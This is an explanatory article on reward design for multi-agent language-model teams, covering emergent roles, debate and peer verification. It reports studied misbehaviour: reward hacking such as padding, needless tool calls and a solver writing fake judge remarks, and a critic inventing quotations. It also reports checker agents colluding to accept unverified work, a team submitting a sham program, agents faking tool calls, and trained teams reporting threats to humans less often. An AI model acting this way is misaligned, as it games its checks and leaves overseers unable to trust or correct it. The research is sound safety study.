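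Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* claims that its agent teams cut the number of critical steps in large searches by a factor of 3 to 4.5. Critical steps have to happen one after another, so cutting them should save time, which merely starting more agents does not. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as coordinators and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once. It was no better at using them to work faster than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This isn't evidence that K2.5 learned to game its bonus, since subagents can also waste time by waiting for one another or repeating work.

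### How members exploit the rewards

Zhang sorts the rewards for language-model teams into eight families:

- one outcome shared by the whole team
- an outcome for each member
- a standard for each role
- scores for intermediate steps
- rewards for using tools
- scores from debates or judges
- rewards for how a coordinator organises the work
- mixtures of these

Mixtures were the most common, with 15 of the survey's 84 works. Additional scores give a member more feedback to learn from, but also more ways to earn reward without helping the team. Zhang describes five kinds of gaming and says that researchers have directly measured at least two, but doesn't specify which. Much of the evidence is designers' reports of failures they guard against.

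For example, Kimi names idle parallel agents as a problem and describes the finished-subtask bonus as a remedy, but the public accounts don't report how often the problem occurred with or without the bonus. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a similar reward, with a bonus that depends on how many calls the coordinator makes in one round. That count can't distinguish useful calls from useless ones, but the reward also includes an efficiency score, which should discourage waste.

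Free-riding can occur when members share a reward, because a member that contributes almost nothing still receives the full score. Zhang lists individual credit as a countermeasure and cites SHARP. The many worker calls that left SHARP's results unchanged aren't proof of free-riding, since a worker can properly do a task that turns out to be unnecessary. The disappearing search agent in *Dr. MAS* isn't a clear case either, since Feng and colleagues trace it to oversized updates.

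Members may also pad their messages when a judge scores what they write. Zhang reports that researchers have seen this in debates between agents, and that one response was to reward how the debate is resolved instead of how much each side writes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, reward the information in a message instead. Each agent in their training game sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. A program calculates how probable the correct option is, given what each agent knows. A message earns

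information value = Σ log₂(probability after the message / probability before it)

with the sum running over the agents that receive it. If a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, it is worth two bits. Repeating the rating is worth nothing, and every statement has a small cost, so padding lowers the reward. Agents might also invent ratings that happen to point to the right option. To prevent this, the method gives a positive reward only to statements that are true and that the agent had grounds for, and it penalises fabrications.

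This training improved all three tested models on seven new collaboration tasks. Each model also shared more of the information that only it had. But the exact calculation requires knowing every fact and which agent has it, which would be hard to arrange for ordinary work such as reviewing the hospital's code.

Rewarding agents for successful tool calls can lead them to make needless ones. Zhang describes this as a recurring problem and cites two methods, MATPO and Agent Lightning, that make the reward for a tool call depend on the result of the whole task. A small bonus for successful calls doesn't always have this effect, since SHARP's trained team used fewer tokens despite having one.

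Finally, a judge can drift along with the members it judges, especially if they come from the same model family. Its scores may keep rising while the work does not improve. SAGE runs this risk because its critic shares the other roles' weights and is not rewarded for accuracy. Drift could explain the run in which accuracy fell while more and more problems passed the critic, but Peng and colleagues did not test this. An outside check limits the damage, and in SAGE an automatic checker, not the critic, decides whether the solver is right. Zhang finds that most countermeasures only detect drift. CriticLean is an exception, since it trains its critic against Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs.

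### Designers set the weights by hand

The designers of every reward mixture in Zhang's survey chose the weights by hand, and none of the methods adjusted them automatically during training. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1. SAGE weights the three parts of the challenger's reward equally and those of the solver's reward 60–20–20. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* adds up its four components without weighting them.

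The choice matters whenever an action helps the team but costs the member some of its local reward. A member gains from such an action only if

α · (gain in team reward) > (loss in local reward)

Suppose a tester could write a demanding test that raises the program's final pass rate by 0.2 but, because it is harder to get right, lowers the tester's expected local reward by 0.3. The tester would gain from writing it only if α were above 1.5. Even then, the algorithm would have to let each test affect the team result, for example by finishing the task separately from every candidate, as C3 does.

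A very large α makes the reward almost a pure team reward, with the same noise, so raising α isn't a simple solution. Zhang suggests adapting single-agent methods that balance several objectives as training proceeds. These could keep one component from dominating another, but a designer would still have to decide how much each one matters.

### Little evidence on safety

None of these training experiments tested whether the trained team was safe. They mostly measured accuracy on mathematics, code, games and question answering. Zhang's overview of representative work up to May 2026 shows the same gap. Zhang marks only one group, which consists of benchmarks, as studying safety directly. All but one of the groups of training methods are blank in the safety column. The exception is marked as indirect evidence and includes a method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

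DAC rewards a member for declining to answer when it lacks enough evidence. Park and colleagues found that the generator's answers were much less accurate on the questions where it would have abstained, so abstaining could usefully trigger another search or a request for help. But they turned abstention off for the main benchmark tests, so those results show how well the team answers when it must answer every question.

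The *Dr. MAS* results make it more plausible that a team could learn to drop its privacy reviewer, the worry raised earlier. Feng and colleagues' team of agents stopped calling its search agent, and the problem was obvious because accuracy fell. If the score ignored privacy, no similar fall would reveal that a team had stopped using its privacy reviewer.

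## How roles form under one shared reward

Designers chose the roles of the coders, searchers and critics described so far, and most of these agents had a score based on their role. Roles can also develop during training when every member receives the same reward. Each member is then rewarded for whatever improves the team's result, which is often a job its teammates aren't doing.

Suppose a team of two earns 1 if exactly one member cleans while the other cooks, and 0 otherwise. If the members clean with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected reward is

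p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Raising p₁, the probability that member 1 cleans, changes the team's expected reward at a rate of 1 − 2p₂. If member 2 happens to clean 60% of the time, member 1 helps the team by cleaning less. Once member 1 cleans less than half the time, member 2 helps by cleaning more. Training therefore widens a small initial difference until one member always cleans and the other always cooks, and which member takes which role depends on chance.

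Two members that behave alike (p₁ = p₂) can't reach that result. The best they can do is choose at random and succeed half the time. Members need something that lets them differ, such as separate weights or different observations. Language models that share weights can differ if their contexts contain different text.

### ROMA and RODE

Before researchers trained teams of language models, they studied this problem with small networks that control characters in games. If all agents share one policy, it has to represent every skill the team needs. If each has its own, several agents may have to learn the same skill separately. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, looked for a middle way, in which agents share what they learn to the extent that their roles are similar. During play, the method works as follows:

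1. A network called the role encoder reads an agent's current observation and outputs the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution.
2. The algorithm draws the agent's role from this distribution. A role is simply a point described by three numbers.
3. A second network, the role decoder, turns the point into the weights of the agent's own policy. Agents with nearby roles therefore behave alike.

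The team reward alone did not turn these points into useful roles, so Wang and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One makes an agent's role identifiable from its behaviour. Without it, a role could change from moment to moment, because the encoder's only input is the current observation. An additional network estimates the role from the agent's past observations and actions, and training penalises the gap between this estimate and the encoder's output. This increases the conditional mutual information I(ρ_i; τ_i | o_i), which measures how much agent i's history τ_i reveals about its role ρ_i beyond what its current observation o_i does.

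The other term makes roles distinct. For every pair of agents i and j, training pushes towards

I(ρ_i; τ_j | o_j) + d(τ_i, τ_j) > U

where d is a learned measure of how differently the two agents behave and U is a fixed threshold. A pair can satisfy this if agent i's role fits agent j's behaviour, or if the two behave very differently. The term also keeps the number of differing pairs small, so agents gather into a few roles instead of each having its own.

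Wang and colleagues tested the method on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where it outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, roles at first depended on position, which helped the agents form an arc. Later, roles depended on health, with the healthiest marines moving forward to draw fire while injured ones shot from a distance.

On a map where one unit could heal the others, the team began to win after the healer's role separated from the rest, about 6 million steps into training. It improved further as the roles of the two kinds of fighter separated. The team never won on that map without the two added terms, one for distinct roles and one for identifiable roles. The term for distinct roles contributed more.

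A role can also harm the member that has it. On another map, the team learned to send two members forward, one at a time, to set off the enemy's exploding units while everyone else stayed back. Both died, but the plan still raised the expected shared reward because it made the team more likely to win.

RODE, a successor from later in 2020, starts from actions instead of observations. It learns how each action tends to affect the environment and groups actions with similar effects. Each group defines a role. An agent picks a role every few steps and, until it picks again, chooses only among that role's actions. This makes learning easier because the agent has fewer options to explore at a time.

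Both methods suit agents that choose from a short list of moves. Language-model agents can write almost anything, and the 2026 experiments trained them without a special term for roles.

### Four identical agents and one reward

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, left out nearly all the usual structure. A team consists of copies of one small model with no leader, roles or turn order. Each agent works on its own copy of the task, can message its teammates, and decides when to read their messages. The whole team receives

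reward = S · (1 − 0.25 · share of the team's token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. For each problem, eight separate teams of four make an attempt. The algorithm compares the eight rewards and gives everything a team's members wrote the same advantage. It makes no attempt to work out who contributed what.

In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team had to return all four in order. Training raised the success rate from 1.6% to 93%. Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on having every agent announce its number once. Teams of eight, twice the size used in training, solved more than 25 times as many problems as the best alternative method, although every method performed poorly with sixteen agents.

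This task gave the four agents no reason to specialise, and the shared reward led them all to learn the same routine rather than separate roles.

The other task was to find the exit of a maze, where agents with similar habits tend to try the same door first. In teams trained with messages, agents divided the search by announcing which branch each would take and which branches were empty. These teams solved 90% of the mazes, compared with 70% for teams trained without messages. Four agents trained alone and run side by side solved 80%, but the difference between them and the teams trained with messages was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

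The agents learned this way of dividing the search from scripted explorers that claimed branches and reported dead ends. Jha and colleagues trained the agents to imitate these explorers before reinforcement learning. Teams trained without the imitation stage solved only 13.5% of the mazes.

### Rewarding each agent for its own success

Jha and colleagues also trained teams in which each agent was rewarded only for its own success. In the maze, this worked as well as the team reward, with 91% success. Any agent could reach the exit alone, and reports from teammates helped it do so.

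With the private numbers, the success rate was only 13%. An agent gains nothing by sending its number, which helps only the other agents. Agents increasingly read their teammates' messages before sending anything, and many never sent any. Late in training, silent agents gave the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. But teams with a silent agent succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams working on the same problem, and a team reward would reflect only that loss.

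The agents that never sent a message don't seem to have decided to stay silent through reasoning. They mentioned reward or credit in about 1% of their turns, and in 47% they were planning to send their number. Their prompt described one reward shared by the whole team, with no bonus for individual correctness, but their behaviour followed the different reward used in training.

Jha and colleagues ran each condition only once, with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact figures could change if the experiment were repeated. The main result would probably hold, because the gap between 93% and 13% is so large.

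### Cleaners and eaters

Lasting roles appeared in Cleanup, a game in which seven agents share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, but cleaning it earns nothing directly. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) rewarded every agent with the total number of apples the team ate. The agents shared a frozen language model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. At each decision, an agent chose from a list of feasible actions, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt.

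Three agents became eaters and three became cleaners that ate no apples, although nobody had labelled them. The seventh hardly moved. The adapters started with slightly different random weights, and each learned only from its own agent's decisions, so early differences could grow, as in the example of the cook and the cleaner.

A shared adapter prevented the agents from dividing into cleaners and eaters. They all learned to behave alike, and the team ate 0.1 apples per game on average, compared with 93 for the team with separate adapters. During training, the shared-adapter team's score sometimes jumped when all the agents happened to do one useful job, then fell because nobody was doing the other. Separate adapters alone were not enough. When agents wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples and no stable roles formed. Mao and Perrault checked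 the division into cleaners and eaters in only one training run.

The same method produced a less useful division of labour in Overcooked, a cooking game. In a kitchen where either of two agents could make soup alone, one did almost all the work while the other waited on 72% of its turns. The idle agent still received the full team reward. It had learned to deliver soup, since it could do so when placed in the kitchen alone, but it rarely did so with a partner present. In another kitchen, where neither agent could finish a soup without the other, the pair learned to hand over ingredients and delivered 7.6 soups per game.

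A designer who looked only at the scores would think both teams had succeeded. Mao and Perrault conclude that a high team reward is not enough to show that members are cooperating.

### Avalon-M1's chief executive and specialists

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams on much longer tasks, including software projects, financial trading and scientific research. A single model with 120 billion parameters plays both the chief executive, who coordinates the team, and up to eight specialists, so members differ only in their contexts. The chief executive reads the task, decides whom to hire, writes each specialist's role description, and can fire specialists later. The team has shared files and a message board, and every member can read the full record of any teammate's work, including its reasoning.

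The collective score is the total reward the team earns before a deadline. The deadline was extended from two hours to just over five during training. The algorithm gives the same advantage to everything the members write, which makes each member's own effect hard to see. This is the learnability problem of team rewards, and because of it Zarov and colleagues needed large batches to get a usable signal. Each of the 200 training steps used between 200 and 900 groups of 16 attempts.

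The designers imposed some of the structure by supplying the chief executive and penalising teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. They also acknowledge that the model's earlier training on human text may have influenced which roles it created.

The trained model did better with up to eight hires than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. Much of the gain came from extra computation. On the benchmarks where the team was ahead, a single agent made to write as many tokens as the team recovered about four-fifths of the gain, but took about three times as long. Teams didn't help on the coding benchmarks overall.

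The teams' organisation changed more than one might expect from their scores. In 15 kinds of software-building task, lead roles such as lead engineer made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps, then rose to 11% by the end. The leads built more than they managed, making twice as many calls to tools that produce work as other specialists did. Only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Opening plans changed in the same direction. Plans that split the code into components fell from 71% to 36%, while plans in which one agent builds and others test and review rose from 22% to 49%.

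Checking also became more common, although checkers received no separate reward. The share of teams in which at least one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and reviewing roles rose from 13% to 26% of hires. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of teams at the start of training and nearly 60% near the end. Under a collective score, an agent gets the same reward for finding a colleague's bug as for fixing its own.

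Members can also gain together by exploiting a flaw in the score. One team that had to write a database server in Rust handed in a Rust program that only started a Python server. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 of their training environments revealed some form of the reference answer, and they had to repair environments throughout the run.

### Fewer reports to humans

Zarov and colleagues tested the model's behaviour at ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200, running each of three scenarios 30 times at every point. The scenarios draw on an incident in July 2026 in which isolated AI agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none of them alerted a human.

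| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans at step 50 | Reports later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | No agent took control | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 on |
| Engineers receive a doctored safety report to sign | At least 99% refused at every point | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents press the team to join a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

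Nearly all agents continued to refuse. In the control scenario, at least 88% of agents considered taking over at every point, and all of them decided against it. But reports to humans fell early in the control and cyberattack scenarios and did not recover. In the scenario with the doctored report, reports to humans fell and then recovered, with no statistically significant difference between steps 50 and 200. For the last three tests in the cyberattack scenario, the agents that put pressure on the team ran on a different version of the model, although reports had almost disappeared by then.

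This matters because if every member refuses to join an attack but none reports it, the people responsible don't learn that other agents are planning one.

Zarov and colleagues call the pattern organisational insularity. They hypothesise that training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the team, which biased them towards dealing with one another. They state that their experiments do not isolate this cause. They did not train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the collective reward may have had nothing to do with the decline. They also cite *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), in which Agrawal and colleagues found that single agents report wrongdoing less often when their tasks are more complex or offer alternatives to reporting.

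The lack of a reward would not by itself make reports rarer, because training has no direct effect on an action that never comes up. For the hypothesis to hold, some behavior that training did reward would have to carry over, perhaps a habit of spending time only on what raises the score before the deadline. The recovery in one scenario is hard to explain either way, since nothing suggests that training had begun to reward reports.

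Tests with economic games fit the idea of such a habit. In one game, agents could contribute to a common pool. At step 100 they contributed 81% of what they had, but this fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at around half. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In another game, agents chose between a small, safe gain and a larger one that required six of the eight to join in. The share that took the risk fell from 98% to 56%. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasted where rules enforced it or it brought a benefit within the task, and declined where it depended on trust or brought no such benefit. Agents trained on a collective score had not become more cooperative in general.

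In a game with two teams, agents could also spend tokens on a pool that benefited everyone, but this pool never received more than 1% of the tokens.

### Narrow roles and missing duties

Members that share one reward can still pursue only part of the goal, because a learned role can narrow what a member attends to, even if a better result anywhere in the team would raise its reward. In Avalon-M1's software teams, the chief executive read the lead's record 25 times as often as other specialists' records. It looked at those other records 89% less than at comparable specialists' records in teams without a lead. This saves time, but a chief executive that follows the hospital's booking system through its lead engineer could easily miss a privacy leak in someone else's module.

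The reward may also leave out duties to people outside the team. If the hospital's tests don't cover privacy, a member that noticed a leak would earn no reward for telling the hospital.

Agents continued to recognise what was wrong in the scenarios while they reported it less often, so narrow attention does not explain most of the decline in reporting. The last cyberattack test, at step 200, is a partial exception. At least one agent considered alerting the humans in charge in only 70% of runs, compared with 97% to 100% in tests up to step 180.

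Showing members more of the team's work would probably do little to produce the missing reports, since Avalon-M1's agents could already read everything their teammates wrote. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding reports to people outside the team, which requires giving agents a way to send them. Rewarding every report would give agents a reason to raise false alarms, so the training would also need situations where nothing is wrong and agents should keep working.

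## Members rewarded for checking or opposing one another

A designer can also deliberately give members conflicting objectives. In court, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each argue for one side. Neither has the job of finding the truth, but a judge may learn more from the two of them than from one neutral investigator. Similarly, the designer could reward one agent for defending a piece of work and another for finding faults in it.

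### Paying one agent for each side

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the standard economic argument for this design, which applies when a designer can base pay on the final decision but not on the evidence behind it. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) had already set out a small example, which fits the hospital's booking system.

Suppose the hospital can release the system everywhere, withdraw it, or keep it in a limited trial. One search could find evidence for release, and another could find evidence for withdrawal. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds with probability 0.6. If only one search succeeds, the hospital chooses the option its evidence supports. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the trial continues.

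The hospital wants both searches. If it hires a single agent and pays it w for any decision other than continuing the trial, the agent can expect

- 0 if it doesn't search
- 0.6w − 1 if it makes one search
- 0.48w − 2 if it makes both

The agent never gains from the second search, however high w is, because new evidence for the other side is more likely to cancel a success than to create one. Paying the agent for a continued trial doesn't help, since an agent that did nothing would collect that payment every time.

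Now suppose the hospital hires two agents and pays each only when the decision goes its way. If both search, each wins with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A payment of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, covers an agent's cost of searching, so slightly more makes searching worthwhile. The hospital pays an average of about 2 for both searches, which is their combined cost.

If each search succeeds with probability 0.4 instead, a single agent will make both searches, but only for a payment of at least 12.5, or 6 on average. The average total payment to two advocates is still 2.

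If the hospital could reward each piece of evidence directly, a single agent would do just as well. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side. An agent rewarded for release gains nothing by mentioning a privacy leak it finds. Tirole expects such concealment to leave the status quo in place too often.

The order of the searches can matter too. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) consider searches that take time. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, so it gives up unless the status quo also pays. Having the advocates search one after the other solves this, because the designer can set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first found. The drawback is a slower decision or less searching.

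In these models, agents can't forge evidence, and the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from it. Language models can make up evidence, so a team of AI advocates also needs a judge that can detect when they do.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. A typical version goes like this:

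1. One model answers a question.
2. A second model, about as capable, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. In some versions, the two reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The training algorithm rewards each debater for winning.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes a single step, a call to an outside library, and the remaining disagreement is about which version of the library the live system uses. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

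The hope is that a false answer has a flaw that a capable opponent can show the judge. Honest answers would then win more often, and honesty would be an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder problems this way than it could alone. Their proof assumes that the judge answers the small final question correctly and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

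### Flaws that neither debater can locate

A dishonest debater can build an argument whose error no realistic opponent can find. Suppose the debate is about whether a huge number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false. But to win, the honest debater has to say which one, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in experiments.

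A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge and the debaters can focus on one small part of the argument.

In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until the last round, when human judgement settles the matter. In each round the prover earns, up to a scaling factor,

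direction × (outcome − estimator's probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Before the last round, it comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover can also profit from inconsistencies. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and claims that the estimate is too low, and a person then checks the subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. The average gain is zero, so the prover can't exploit the estimator's honest doubt.

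Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds for a debate with d levels of splitting. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator, needing not much more computation than the prover, that holds the prover's average to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + a small error

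The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, errors in a quarter of those studies would overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with a hundred steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100, and small doubts about each step are enough to make the whole proof doubtful. When ρ is this large, the protocol rejects sound arguments along with unsound ones, but it still does not reward false ones.

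The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The procedure for constructing the estimator needs the right answers, so nobody could run it. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The result is still theoretical, and it doesn't protect against systematic errors in the human judgements at the end.

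### Experiments with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The model played both the solver and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge and stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither the judge nor the training algorithm had the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

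Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began adding remarks to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all its solutions included them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the extra two points because a designer who has no right answers to measure against can't tell when to stop training.

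The researchers also had to restrict the critic. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In one version, the researchers prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it lost reward by conceding. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic won with spurious objections.

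Debate can also help a judge without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on programming and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

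In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the work less after the critic objected, summarising the objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a designer could test for both problems before relying on a critic.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single model that argued for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude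 Sonnet 4 appeared to drop from 85.3% to 79.0%. Most settings with AI judges showed no comparable gain.

### Training a prover to be checkable

Prover-verifier training aims to produce solutions that a weaker checker can follow without a critic's help. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues developed a version for language models in 2024. A large model, the prover, earns reward in an honest role for correct solutions that convince a small verifier, and in a deceptive role for wrong solutions that do. The verifier then trains on both kinds, labeled by whether they reach the right answer, and learns to reject the misleading ones. Over several rounds, the honest prover has to write solutions that the verifier can tell apart from convincing wrong ones.

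This method needs right answers during training, unlike Kenton and colleagues' debaters. The designer has to hope the clear style carries over to problems without available answers.

Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can also reduce its accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the two objectives between members. A fixed solver finds the answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. At equilibrium, the rewritten solution is faithful to the solver's and easy to check. In the experiments, training was stable and the solutions became easier to follow without a loss of accuracy. However, the evidence that they are easier to follow is qualitative, and the method has not yet been tested with human readers.

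Pairing a solver with a translator is a good case for partial objectives, since neither member has to trade one aim against the other. But the translator's faithfulness matters as much as its clarity, because a translator that corrected a wrong step without reporting it would make the solver look more reliable than it is.

### Checkers that share the same errors

Adding checkers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of faults get past all three, but if the reviewers are copies that miss the same faults, 20% still do. A coder and a reviewer that run on the same model may overlook the same privacy leak, even if their prompts set them against each other.

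In Carro and colleagues' panels of three to seven AI judges, adding judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy, whether they voted separately or discussed the case. In panels of identical models, minority judges that started with the right answer switched more often than those that started with the wrong one, even when the judge that was right had been more confident. The reverse was true in panels of different models. Among people, by contrast, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

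Opposition can be useful even between members that share a model. Kenton and colleagues' solver and critic had the same weights, but the critic's reward pushed it to look for faults. It still couldn't point out a fault that the model couldn't recognise.

### How two checkers learn to approve each other

Members that check each other repeatedly can stop checking without ever agreeing to do so. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied this in a game that Xinrui Shi and colleagues had designed earlier that year. Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember what happened in each. An episode has four steps:

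1. Each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records, which produces a log of its work.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages.
3. Each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log.
4. Both learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each writes a private note for later episodes.

In the main setting, messages are limited to 200 characters. The logs are thousands of characters long, so they never arrive in full, and the rule therefore requires rejecting the work every time. But the agents' work is correct about 87% of the time, and both agents earn 10 points for each correct verdict. Accepting all work without checking therefore earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rule earns 1.3.

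No pair broke the rule together in the first episode. Agents that had rejected correct work then read that they had been wrong and started to reinterpret the rule in their notes. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted work without the log in 65% of episodes, and every pair eventually did so regularly. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, though it requires no secret plan or intent to deceive.

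More capable models weren't safer. When Shi and colleagues ran models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most and colluded in 82% of episodes, while the much smaller Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14%. Better work can even make the problem worse, because the more often a peer is right, the more often feedback contradicts an agent that insists on evidence.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

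A penalty for accepting bad work seems like the obvious remedy, but it has to grow as the agents improve. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs an additional λ. If a peer is right with probability p, blind acceptance still pays unless

λ ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty must be about 11 when peers are right 87% of the time, and 36 when they are right 95% of the time. PROVE, the training method Luo and colleagues propose, avoids this by basing the reward on whether the evidence arrived.

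| Complete log received? | Verdict | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Matches the truth | 1 |
| Yes | Doesn't match | −1 |
| No | Reject | 0 |
| No | Accept | −1 |

Without the log, an agent always does better to reject, however reliable its peer is. But it does best by getting the log and judging it correctly, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy when logs can get through. A simple program, not another model, checks whether the log arrived.

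The algorithm compares each verdict with the same verdict in other runs, and credits each private note for the verdict that follows it. It also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, because they use the same weights for working and checking. In a comparison after four training updates, leaving out that reward cut task success from 86.7% to 80.8% and raised collusion from 8.3% to 25.0%.

The full training used 192 interactions of six episodes each. Luo and colleagues then tested the model on new tasks over ten episodes.

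| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved, including runs where logs could be sent | 87.0% | 86.5% |

During these tests, the agents still read that their rejections were wrong. Before training, they responded with a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and usually acted on it. After training, they wrote such notes 32% of the time and acted on 9% of them. The effect also held when only one agent was trained. That agent accepted an untrained partner's work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts.

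In this setting, though, a pair that follows the rule perfectly rejects everything, including the 87% of work that is correct, so it keeps bad work out without telling it apart from good work. The test in which agents could send their logs is more useful. The trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time once the complete log had arrived, about the same as before, while acceptances without the complete log fell from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts. That is a much smaller improvement, although about 64% of the acceptances still counted as unverified followed a log that was complete except for its formatting, or at least 90% complete.

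The same approach could work wherever a program can confirm that a checker has the required evidence, such as test results for a code change. It doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, such as a rule against the hospital's system collecting more patient data than it needs. The evidence also has to come through a channel that the agents can't tamper with. Luo and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident, which found that the agents had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. They suggest using signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

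### Leaving nothing to gain from agreement

The peer-checking game encouraged collusion because both agents could score highly together. Kenton and colleagues' debaters could not, because the judge's votes divided a fixed total of 1 between them.

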